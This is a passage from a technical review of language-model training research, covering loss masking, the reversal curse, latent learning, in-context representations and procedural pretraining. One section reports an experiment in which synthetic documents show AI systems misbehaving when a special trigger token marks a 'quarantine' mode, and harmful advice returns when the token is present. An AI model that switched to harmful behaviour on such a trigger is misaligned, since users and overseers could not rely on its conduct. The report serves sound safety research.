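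Lao considers the objection that the distinction between labelled and unlabelled training is only one of wording, because every learning system depends on human choices. He agrees that learning without assumptions is impossible, but thinks this is a reason to state the assumptions, so that others can tell when a method is likely to fail. He also accepts that some useful signals come from geometry or motion instead of human judgement. For example, a network can learn to estimate distance from how several views of a scene fit together.

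Halvagal and Zenke's learning rule could get such a signal from video. But their deep network learned from altered photographs, so its success at recognising objects also depended on people deciding what it should ignore.

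## Text a model reads but is not trained to predict

In Baeumel and colleagues' addition experiments, the loss covered only the answers, so the networks read the questions but were not trained to predict them. Engineers can use loss masking to do the same with any part of a text. Ordinary next-token prediction, by contrast, trains a model to predict the tokens it reads.

### How a masked token still changes the weights

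A language model that reads the four tokens A B C D predicts each token from the ones before it. Its ordinary loss is

L = −log p(B | A) − log p(C | A, B) − log p(D | A, B, C)

If B and C carry no loss, only the last term remains:

L = −log p(D | A, B, C)

Nothing now trains the model to produce B or C in this text, but they can still help it to predict D. The model makes that prediction at the position of C, where attention collects information from A, B and C. In a simplified attention layer, this information is a weighted sum

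o = a_A v_A + a_B v_B + a_C v_C

where each v is a vector that the layer computes from one token, and the attention weights a add up to 1. As in ordinary next-token prediction, the gradient pushes o towards the output vector of the token that came next, here D. Call this push g. The vector v_B then receives the push a_B g. With attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, B gets half of the push on o. Training changes the weights that produced v_B, and B's word vector along with them, so that B becomes a better clue to D. It also increases the attention to B if v_B points further in the direction of g than o does.

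The gradient from the error on D reaches B's representations in earlier layers, because later tokens can attend to them. B's representation after the last layer receives no gradient, because it is used only to predict C, and that prediction carries no loss.

If no later token carries a loss, B and C have no effect on training. When the text ends after C, for example, the loss has no terms left, so there is no gradient. A loss on an earlier token would not make the model learn from B and C, because a language model predicts each token only from the text before it.

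### Recognising toxic text without writing it

Developers often remove toxic text from training data so that models will not imitate it, but a model that has read few insults may also be worse at recognising them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, proposed keeping the text and changing its loss. Their method, SLUNG, labels each token as low-risk or high-risk. Low-risk tokens keep the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token. For high-risk tokens, they tested two alternatives:

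- Masking sets the loss to 0.
- Unlikelihood sets it to −log(1 − p), which penalises the model for expecting the token. The penalty is 0.01 when p is 0.01 and 0.69 when p is 0.5.

They used OLMo 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, whose developers had filtered toxic text from its training data. Starting shortly before the end of its pretraining, they trained it on another four billion tokens, including 212 million from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier rated 97 million of these as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. The masked version had no loss on the possibly and definitely toxic tokens. The unlikelihood version penalised the model only for predicting definitely toxic tokens and trained it to predict the rest, because penalising possibly toxic tokens too had slightly harmed the model.

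Wang and colleagues measured understanding by fitting linear probes to the last layer to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. They measured generation by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the results with an automatic toxicity rating. A model trained to predict all the Reddit text wrote significantly more toxic continuations than any other. The original OLMo wrote the least toxic ones, but probes on it were the least accurate. Probes on both SLUNG versions were more accurate than probes on the model trained to predict everything. Adding only the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve the probes, so the gain came from reading toxic text rather than from exposure to Reddit text in general.

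The unlikelihood penalty apparently made the model worse at predicting ordinary text that resembled the toxic documents. On harmless Reddit text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked model. Masking also worked better with larger amounts of toxic text. When Wang and colleagues increased the amount from 20 million to 320 million tokens, the masked model's probes improved while its output became only slightly more toxic.

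A probe shows only that toxicity is easy to decode, and the model might not use this information. The experiment also began with a model that had almost finished pretraining and already represented most of the words in the toxic comments. Wang and colleagues chose this set-up because of its cost and left pretraining from scratch with SLUNG to future work. Their results show that masked text can improve existing representations, but not that a model could learn to understand toxic language from masked text alone.

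### Learning facts about people without learning their names

A second SLUNG experiment tested behaviour directly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on statements about fictional authors, applying either masking or unlikelihood to the authors' names. One statement gives Roshni Rahman's genre as "Chick Lit". The masked model was not trained to write her name, but it was still trained to predict her genre, and attending to her name helped. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models questions about the authors and had GPT-4o, a larger language model, judge the answers.

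| Model | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Trained on every token | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The masked model learned most of what the fully trained model did. The original OLMo often used names because it copied them from the questions, while the masked model wrote "she" or "he". Wang and colleagues found this notable because nothing in the masked loss penalises a name. They concluded that removing the incentive to write names was enough to cause the change.

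In theory, masking a token in the loss can lower the probability the model gives it. Suppose that a name follows a certain opening in three of five training texts and "She" follows it in the other two. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives the name a probability of 0.6 and "She" a probability of 0.4. If the name is masked, only the two terms for "She" remain, and they are lowest when "She" has a probability of 1, so the name's probability falls towards zero. Masking a token leaves its probability unchanged only if the model never has to predict a different token in a similar context.

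### When the useful tokens are masked too

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did use loss masking in pretraining from scratch, but with the opposite aim of producing models that lacked medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and used a classifier to find the medical tokens. In some models, they masked the loss on these tokens. In others, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder so the model could not read them.

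The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, while their scores in subjects unrelated to biology did not fall. This is consistent with the experiment with the fictional authors because the two studies masked different things. A model can learn from a masked token only what helps it predict the scored tokens that follow. Wang and colleagues masked the names and kept the loss on the facts. In a medical article, the facts consist largely of medical tokens, so masking those tokens removes most of the predictions that would require medical knowledge.

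The model still seems to have learned something from the masked medical text. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text the largest models needed in fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model. Their reference was a model that had learned medicine normally and then undergone a standard procedure for removing knowledge. The masked model needed 3 times as much text as this reference model, and the model with placeholders needed 13 times as much. Reading the medical tokens during pretraining thus reduced the amount of text needed to learn medicine later by a factor of about four.

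Rathi and Radford's probes also suggest another explanation for SLUNG's results. Probes on filtered models separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, but did poorly at separating neurology from infectious diseases. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models mainly distinguish text they were trained to predict from text they were not. A toxicity probe could rely on the same difference. But unfamiliarity alone does not explain SLUNG's advantage, because toxic text was also unfamiliar to the OLMo model trained only on harmless Reddit sentences, and that model's probes did not improve.

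### A token that a model learns to read but not to write

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, masked a single token that they had invented. They wanted to fine-tune a model on harmful advice without making it harmful in normal use. They added the token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and trained the model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. In these documents, AI systems misbehave when the token marks a "quarantine" mode but behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the instructions at the start of every conversation.

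Without the token in its instructions, the finished model gave risky advice in 21% of cases. A model with the same fine-tuning but without the documents or a dedicated token did so in 49%. When the token was present, the harmful behaviour returned, even though the model had never been trained to write the token. The fine-tuning seems to have created much of this effect, because models whose documents were about harmless topics, such as baking, also became much more harmful when the token was present.

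To test the effect of masking, O'Brien and colleagues trained another version with the same data and settings, but with a loss on the new token at every stage. Averaged over five kinds of fine-tuning data, the masked model was "markedly safer" without the token and slightly more capable. Both versions were equally harmless before they learned the risky advice. O'Brien and colleagues call the reason "poorly understood". They compared only one masked and one unmasked version. The mask was either on or off throughout training, so the comparison cannot show at which stage masking matters.

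Learning to predict the token may tie the quarantine mode to the words around it, though this is untested. To predict the token, a model has to recognise the kind of text that precedes it, and similar wording might then trigger the mode without the token. Such wording affected even the masked model, which gave risky advice in 51% of cases when its instructions mentioned a "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, and in 38% when they mentioned a "sandbox mode". If this explanation is right, the same phrases should affect the unmasked model more strongly.

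### The reversal curse

A model can also learn to predict a text but be unable to use its information to answer another question. The best-known case is the reversal curse (Berglund and colleagues, 2024). A language model trained on statements of the form "X is Y's son" often fails to complete "Y is X's parent" (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025, *Latent learning*).

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a common summary of the reversal curse, that a model learns "A is B" but not "B is A", can mislead because swapping the names does not always give a true statement. The relation must be inverted too, so the reverse of "Plato taught Aristotle" is "Aristotle was taught by Plato".

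A model can fail to learn the reverse of a fact because the loss does not train it to predict in that direction. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" includes a term for predicting "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", but none for predicting "Plato" from "Aristotle". The gradient therefore strengthens the path from the representation of Plato to the output vector of Aristotle, but answering the reverse question requires a path from the representation of Aristotle to the output vector of Plato. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. In that model, one block of the weight matrix stores the forward facts, and the block needed for the reverse facts stays at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones.

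A model might also fail because it has not learned that "taught" and "was taught by" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated the two explanations in controlled experiments and found that the order of the text was the main cause. When the training data contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, changed the training objective instead of the data. They tested models on the reverse of facts that appeared in only one direction during training. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored near 0%. They also trained BERT to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and a Gemma model to rewrite a sentence in full after reading a version with gaps. These objectives sometimes require a model to work out the name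 that comes first in a fact from the name that comes second. For the simplest dataset, they trained small models from scratch.

| Dataset | Filling in hidden words | Rewriting sentences with gaps | Either objective, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

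In the last column, where the first name was never hidden, the models still read it in every example. The rewriting model also had to write the name, but it could copy it from the sentence before. Reversal worked only if training had required the model to infer the first name from the rest of the fact. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models with masked author names had to predict Roshni Rahman's genre from her name but never her name from her genre, so they would probably fail if asked who writes in that genre.

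Even the models that passed the reversal tests did not seem to represent a fact and its reverse together. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the hidden activity for both directions of 20 facts and found that the two were far apart. With a linear probe, they also found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse. In the rewriting model, this step looked no different from a step between two unrelated facts. The models thus seem to have stored each fact twice, once for each direction, although the researchers note that a non-linear connection is still possible.

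### Trained tasks and latent tasks

Lampinen and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one example of a wider failure of latent learning, the ability that Blodgett's rats showed when food appeared in a maze they had explored without it. Each training sequence contains some information x, then a task t, then the correct output. The same information could be used for another task, t′, which the model has learned to perform on other information. For x, t′ is latent because the model has never produced the correct output for that combination. They claim that the model will then fail at t′ unless x is in its context.

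With x as "Plato taught Aristotle", this gives four predictions:

| Question | With the sentence in context | Without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? (trained) | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? (latent) | Correct | Usually wrong |

A model that passes the other three cells has learned the fact and can reverse such facts when they appear in its input, which rules out simpler explanations.

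Lampinen and colleagues tested the claim with transformers trained from scratch. Their codebook benchmark has 4,096 codes, each of which assigns one of 128 possible output symbols to each of 40 input symbols. For each code, the model trained on one sequence with the full definition, 64 sequences that encoded a message, and 64 with both a definition and a message. In some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definitions but never in the training messages. In the latent test, the model had to encode a message made of these symbols, given only the code's name.

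The model scored close to zero, even though it could recite the definitions and could encode the same symbols with the definition in its context. It lacked practice in using the definitions to encode a message. Word order does not explain the failure, because each input symbol comes before its output both in the training definitions and in the encoded test messages.

The reversal benchmark has 1,000 entities and 20 relations. The model trained on all 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of their reverses, then had to supply the missing 200 reverses. It again scored close to zero. The models had trained to predict the full sequences, including the definitions and the forward facts, so they cannot have failed because they ignored that information. However, these benchmarks tested only the models' answers, so the models' representations may have contained the information in a form the models could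 not use.

A third benchmark is closer to the rat experiments. Agents learned either from reward in 3,072 mazes of 7 by 7 rooms or by imitating the best routes through 100 mazes of 5 by 5 rooms. Each maze contained 20 objects. During training, 15 of them served as goals, while the agents only passed the other 5. When these 5 became goals, the agents did much worse than with the familiar goals. They did not do as badly as the text models, because an agent can sometimes find an object by wandering around.

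### Bringing the original text back

If a model can use information when it is in context, putting the original text back into context should solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues gave their models an "oracle" that always supplied at least one relevant training example and, in most benchmarks, some irrelevant ones too. The models then did very well on the latent codebook and reversal tests. In the mazes, the oracle helped significantly, but the models still did far worse than on familiar goals.

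The models were also given retrieved text during training, but they were not trained to predict it. The gradient from the scored text still flowed back through the retrieved text, as it flows from D to B and C. Retrieval might have helped only by giving the models more text to learn from, so Lampinen and colleagues trained ordinary models on much larger batches, with a loss on every token. The latent scores did not improve. Retrieving irrelevant examples did not help either.

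Models also had to learn how to use the retrieved text. In the reversal data, one in eight training examples contained both directions of a fact, which taught the model to infer one from the other in context. Without these examples, the model with retrieval scored only about 12% on the latent test. In the codebook benchmark, removing the sequences that combined a definition with a message reduced the score to about 6%.

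The oracle avoids the hardest part of using a real memory, finding the right experience among thousands. In the imitation mazes, it had to choose earlier routes that started near the agent's current position. The experiments therefore show what a model could do with the right memory, but not that a practical system would find that memory.

### When models do combine what they have read

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that models with ordinary training sometimes pass latent tests. They built another benchmark from 1,100 entities in a hierarchy of categories, with 64 possible answers per question. In one version, a model could guess many of the answers from associations. For example, a model that has never read that eagles have wings can still guess it if "eagle" often occurs near "bird" and "bird" near "wings". Here the model without retrieval did fairly well, even on reversals. Performance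 fell when the researchers took the wrong answers from the same part of the hierarchy, so that all the options had similar associations.

Other studies report out-of-context generalisation, where a model uses facts from its training documents that are not in its current context. In an example from Berglund and colleagues (2023), one document says that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German, and another says that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin. After training on such documents, a model asked to respond as Latent's AI can answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that associations may explain this too, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low.

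The order of the facts may also help. "Latent AI" comes before "Pangolin" in one document, and "Pangolin" comes before "German" in the other, so the model can follow both links in the direction it learned them. But association does not obviously explain why the model then wrote in German. The documents trained it to predict a statement about speaking German, which is a different task.

In one version of O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the documents described the quarantine mode without showing any conversations in it. These descriptions still reduced the harm from later fine-tuning, though less than documents with examples did. Documents about harmless topics also reduced harmful answers, so part of the effect had little to do with what the documents said about safety. The difference between the quarantine documents and the harmless ones was larger for risky advice, which the model was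 fine-tuned on, than for broader misbehaviour, so the evidence that the model applied what it had read is stronger for risky advice.

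## What a model forms from data seen only in its context window

Lampinen and colleagues' models could reverse a fact in their context, although none of their parameters changed while they read it. Attention makes this possible. Pretraining fixes the rule for computing attention weights, but their values depend on the text. For example, if an attention head attends to the previous token, it adds a transformed copy of that token's representation to the current token's, so "apple" is represented differently after "bird" than after "sand".

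### A walk over familiar words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), tested whether a whole set of words can take on an arrangement that only the context defines. They placed common words at random on a grid, so that a word's neighbours had nothing to do with its meaning. The smallest such grid has four words:

| | |
|---|---|
| apple | bird |
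| sand | milk |

A random walk starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, but never diagonally. It might produce the text "apple bird milk bird apple sand milk". The model reads only this text and must predict the next word. Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to valid neighbours, so after "milk" both "bird" and "sand" count.

Park and colleagues mainly used a grid of 16 words and Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. They averaged each word's representations over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. As the context grew, the plotted averages came to form a grid. They also formed a ring or a honeycomb when the words were arranged in those patterns. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but in layer 26 they were on opposite sides,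 matching their positions in the ring.

Strong existing associations were harder to override. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the first two components still showed the usual order of the week. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, so a plot of only the first two would have missed it. With enough context, the model still predicted steps on the new ring well.

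Park and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which people saw pictures in an order set by a random walk on a graph. Brain scans then showed a map of the graph in regions including the hippocampus, which is important for memory. But unlike Llama's weights, the connections between a person's neurons can change during such an experiment.

### Measuring and explaining the map

Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy to measure how well the representations match the graph. It is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words. Suppose the vectors of the four words start at right angles to each other, each with length 1. Every pair has a squared distance of 2, so the four neighbouring pairs give an energy of 8. If the vectors move to the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the energy falls to 4.

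The energy would also fall if all the vectors shrank or became identical. Later studies therefore divide it by the same sum over all pairs, including the diagonals. In the example, this ratio falls from 8/12 (0.67) to 4/8 (0.5).

In Llama, the energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to predict, and they suggest that it does something equivalent to minimising the energy. They also proved that if representations minimise the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components give a standard drawing of the graph. For the four words, that drawing uses the patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which also put the four seasons on a square.

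### Copying as a simpler explanation

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model can solve the task by copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had studied a mechanism that can do this with two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head adds information about each token to the position after it, so in "apple bird" the position of "bird" also holds information about "apple". When "apple" occurs again, an induction head finds that position and predicts "bird". Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so every copied word is a valid answer.

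The map could be a by-product of the previous-token heads. Over a long walk, "apple" follows "bird" and "sand" about equally often. If each word receives a plain copy of the word before it, the averages are

apple + ½(bird + sand)

milk + ½(bird + sand)

and similarly for the other two. Starting from the four vectors at right angles, the squared distance is now 1 between neighbours and 2 across the diagonals. This is exactly the square from the energy example, although no step searched for a low energy. Arditi applied the same calculation to 16 random vectors on a four-by-four grid, and their first two components showed a clear grid.

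To test the role of copying in Llama, Arditi switched off some of its 1,024 attention heads:

| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

The grid lost its shape without the 32 previous-token heads but remained visible without the 32 induction heads. The model can therefore form the grid and still predict badly.

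Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster. Their baseline assumed that a model predicts perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. But *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the same circuit can add constant pseudo-counts to the steps it has observed, as if it had also seen other words follow. Suppose these pseudo-counts add up to 10 and go almost entirely to words that are not neighbours. Valid neighbours then get 17% of the probability after two occurrences of a word, 50% after ten and 90% after ninety. On Park and colleagues' logarithmic scale, this curve also rises slowly and then faster, so the shape of Llama's curve does not rule out copying.

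Arditi's account does not explain why the grid appears so late. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, and Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 tokens. A single round of mixing should therefore show about as much of the grid after 100 words as after 1,000. Yang, Tanaka and Hu's *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a fuller theory, in which representations converge both across layers and as the context grows. The theory predicts that neighbouring words become more alike and that the energy falls without reaching zero.

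### Does the model use the map?

The map seems to contribute to the model's predictions rather than being only a by-product. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Jack Ransome (2026) removed the three directions that held most of the grid for one arrangement of words. Llama's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no such effect. Switching off 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the grid directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the chance level of 18.8%.

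Copying thus accounts for most of the performance, but the directions that contain the map also contribute. This does not prove that the model reads positions from a map. If previous-token heads create the grid, the same directions also contain traces of the preceding words, which the induction heads need for copying.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama both copies from its context and infers the structure behind it. They mixed passages from a grid walk and a ring walk over the same 16 words and found the two graphs in separate directions. They reason that copying alone would have blended the two. But averaging over a word's neighbours in both graphs might also leave each graph visible in its own directions. Their energy measure for a ring should fall as the ring becomes clearer, but it rose slightly as the context grew, from 0.785 to 0.828.

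Another experiment inserted the representation of the last word in a grid walk into a ring walk that ended on the same word. When inserted at late layers, it made the model favour the word's grid neighbours, including some that never followed that word in the ring text. However, the grid text was long enough to contain those steps, so the inserted representation may already have held an answer copied from it. A better test of inference would require an answer that the model cannot copy from any part of its context.

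### When the answer comes a few tokens later

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a map outside the walk that created it. They call a representation inert if it can be decoded but has no causal effect on the model's response.

Their first experiment kept the next-word prediction task but varied where the walk appeared in a chat. In the prefilled condition, the walk began the model's own answer, and the model only had to continue it. In the instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message, separated from the answer by formatting tokens. The researchers tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. They arranged 16 or 25 words in a grid or a line. For the lines, the text consisted of random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk.

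For each model and graph, they chose the context length at which distances between representations best matched distances on the graph. They then tested 1,000 assignments of words to positions. The models reliably predicted a valid word in the prefilled condition but did poorly in the instruction condition. The representations of the walk matched the graph slightly better in the instruction condition, so a worse match cannot explain the poorer predictions. Extending the context to 1,500 words or pairs did not help.

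Copying would explain the gap. In the prefilled condition, the model predicts from a word in the walk, and an induction head can copy what followed that word earlier. In the instruction condition, the model predicts from a formatting token that never occurred in the walk, so there is no following word to copy. Lepori and colleagues did not switch off any heads to test this.

### Two steps down the grid

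In Lepori and colleagues' second task, adaptive world modelling, the model reads pairs of words after the walk. The pairs follow a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and the model has to apply that rule to a new word. Copying a neighbour isn't enough, because the walk never puts the two words in a pair side by side.

All four models did poorly. They reached about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid, but a model without a map could get close to this by elimination. Only eight pairs of words on that grid are two steps apart in the right direction, and the prompt showed six of them. Those six pairs use 12 of the 16 words, and the question uses another, which leaves three possible answers. Guessing among them would be right a third of the time.

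The models could often learn the rule when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, and some scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid. They had more difficulty applying a map learned from the walk. By the time they had to use the map in the example pairs, the words' representations matched the grid less well than they had in the walk.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given explicit coordinates, both Gemini models were almost perfect. When they saw only a walk and had to describe its structure, they usually recognised a grid of the right size. Strong hints about the grid improved the reasoning models' accuracy, but not to 100%.

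Turning off step-by-step reasoning sometimes greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance, while limiting it generally made Gemini 2.5 Pro's worse. The researchers could not inspect these models' representations, so the results do not show whether the models had formed a map but failed to use it. Newer models may do better.

### Learning to use a map from other examples

Lepori and colleagues added three solved versions of the task to the prompt, all with the same words in the same positions, but the models still did poorly. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, using up to 32 solved examples, each with its own walk and arrangement of words. Accuracy rose in three Qwen3 models on all five graph shapes they tested. Examples from a different kind of graph also helped.

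A linear probe for whether two words were neighbours was about equally accurate with and without the examples, so the improvement did not come from a better map. But the examples moved the map to different directions in the representation, and probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them. Removing the map's directions lowered the probability of the right answer more than removing random directions did, and this difference was larger when the prompt contained examples.

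This suggests that the examples helped the models use a map they had already formed, much as Lampinen and colleagues' models needed practice before they could use retrieved text. The map explains only part of the gain, because the examples may also teach shortcuts, such as ruling out words already seen. The intervention also compared the map only with random directions, not with other task-relevant information.

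### What comes from pretraining

Training with a loss shaped the weights that turn a walk into a map, even though the model uses no loss when it reads the walk. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that ordinary attention heads learn to act as induction heads during standard training. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these heads appear abruptly, just as the model's ability to learn from context improves sharply. Predicting the next token favours such heads because names and phrases often recur within a text.

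The loss does not have to cover every token for this to happen. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* trained a two-layer transformer on lists of labeled items, with a loss only on the final item's label. The model could solve this task by copying the label from an earlier occurrence of the item.

Pretraining also supplies the word vectors the map starts from, which is why the ordinary week remained visible on the scrambled ring. Arditi's calculation with random vectors suggests that a map can form without meaningful word vectors, but the calculation assumed heads that attend to the previous token. Running the same walks through an untrained copy of Llama would show how much of the map depends on training.

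## How earlier data affects what a network learns next

Anything a model learns after pretraining starts from the pretrained weights. These may speed up later learning because they already contain relevant content, such as which words have similar meanings, or general structure, such as a way of finding an earlier token that works for any text. Or gradient descent may make faster progress simply because of the weights' sizes. In Zhong and colleagues' study, mice learned faster after running through the same corridors without reward, but learning curves alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

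An older account concerns where training ends rather than how fast it goes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) argued in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* that unsupervised pretraining works as a regulariser, meaning that it steers training towards solutions that also work on new data. In their account, pretraining puts the weights in a region that later training with labels does not leave.

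A network with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Suppose its loss on the labelled examples is

L(w) = (w² − 1)²

The loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1. Gradient descent in small steps reaches 1 if the weight starts at 0.1, and −1 if it starts at −0.1. If only w = 1 gives the right answers on new data, then pretraining that moves the weight from −0.1 to 0.1 improves the final network, although the final training loss is the same either way.

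This account does not specify which property of the pretraining data determines the region. Several experiments from 2026 investigate this by removing the content from the data.

### Pretraining on brackets, stacks and sorted lists

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the output of simple algorithms before training them on text. Some sequences were correctly matched brackets of several kinds. In others, the model had to copy, reverse or sort a list of random symbols, remove its duplicates, or merge it with another list. In a stack task, the model was given instructions to add an item to a pile or remove the top one, and then had to list what was left. The last type of sequence came from a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones that changes step by step according to a fixed rule.

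None of these sequences contains words or facts. Before training the models on text, the researchers also replaced the models' word vectors with new random ones, so any benefit had to come from the other weights.

The researchers first tested simple skills in two-layer transformers. In one test, the model read 30 pairs of symbols and had to give the partner of one symbol. Accuracy was about 10% without procedural pretraining and 98% after pretraining on brackets. Shuffling the symbols within each pretraining sequence removed the benefit, so the benefit depended on their order, not just on how often each one occurred.

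They then trained larger models on web text, code with comments, and mathematics problems. After a short procedural phase, the models needed less of this data to reach the loss of a model trained on all of it:

| Main training data | Full amount | Procedural tokens | Share of the full amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million tokens | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code with comments | 1 billion tokens | 2.1 million | 67% |
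| Mathematics problems | 1.6 billion tokens | 10.4 million | 86% |

Procedural pretraining also improved models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. A few million tokens were often enough, and adding more did not always help.

To find out which weights produced the benefit, Jiang and colleagues kept some of the pretrained layers and reset the rest to random values. Besides attention layers, transformers have multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Keeping the attention layers worked best for code without comments, keeping the MLP layers worked best for natural language, and keeping both worked best for mathematics problems and code with comments. For natural language, keeping just the MLP layers reduced the web text the model needed from 55% to 42%. This result is surprising because researchers believe that MLP layers store facts, and procedural data contains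 none.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether pretraining helped only by giving the weights better sizes. They shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserved their sizes but destroyed their arrangement, and accuracy dropped sharply. This is good evidence that the models had learned some structure. But the test used the small models and symbol tasks, so the gains on natural language could still have a different cause.

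### Repeating the experiment in six languages

In 2025, Michael Hu and colleagues reported, based on a single run, that pretraining on brackets reduced the amount of English text a model needed by 33%. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar tested this with six European languages, two tokenizers and four kinds of bracket sequence. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which determine random choices such as the initial weights. With their smallest models, pretraining on brackets helped in all three runs for 20 of the 48 combinations and hurt in all three for 6. For the other 22, it helped in some runs and hurt in others.

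If each run were equally likely to gain or lose, about 6 combinations would gain in every run and about 6 would lose in every run. Brackets therefore seem to help on average, though the combinations are not fully independent because several share a baseline.

The benefit depended heavily on the language and the tokenizer. English gained consistently in 7 of its 8 combinations, compared with 13 of 40 for the other languages, so Hu and colleagues' single run in English was a favourable test. Of the 20 consistent gains, 15 came with Llama's tokenizer. The other tokenizer, Gemma's, splits the numbers that stand for brackets into digits, which may make the pattern harder to learn.

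### Larger models and longer training

Riazhskykh and colleagues trained on only about 655 million tokens of text, and a head start could disappear with more text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Their models spent the first 500 training steps on synthetic data, usually interleaved brackets. Control models spent those steps on ordinary text.

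Training on brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 points for models with 500 million parameters, 1.4 for 1 billion and 1.3 for 3 billion. The control models' scores changed by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points. In a longer run with 3 billion parameters, the model trained on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the bracket training saved at least 21 billion tokens and used about 1% of the training compute. With 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points.

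Most of these comparisons used one run per model, which is a weakness given how much the random seed affected the smaller models. The longer runs improved at all 14 points the researchers tested, but those points come from only three pairs of models.

The "grammatical prior" in the title is Hu and colleagues' explanation of the benefit. Brackets can be nested like clauses in a sentence, so learning to match them might prepare a model for grammar. If so, bracket training should help a model prefer grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models of three sizes on four mixtures of text and tested all 12 combinations. Grammar scores rose by more than they usually fluctuate during training in only one combination, while benchmark scores did so in 10.

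In all 12 combinations, the models got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, and in 7 the improvement exceeded the usual fluctuation. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore argue that bracket training teaches models to retrieve specific earlier tokens, because closing a bracket requires finding the one that opened it. Induction heads do a similar look-up. In the longer runs, however, benchmark scores rose at all 14 points, while retrieval improved at only 10. Retrieval may explain part of the benefit, but it does not track the benefit closely.

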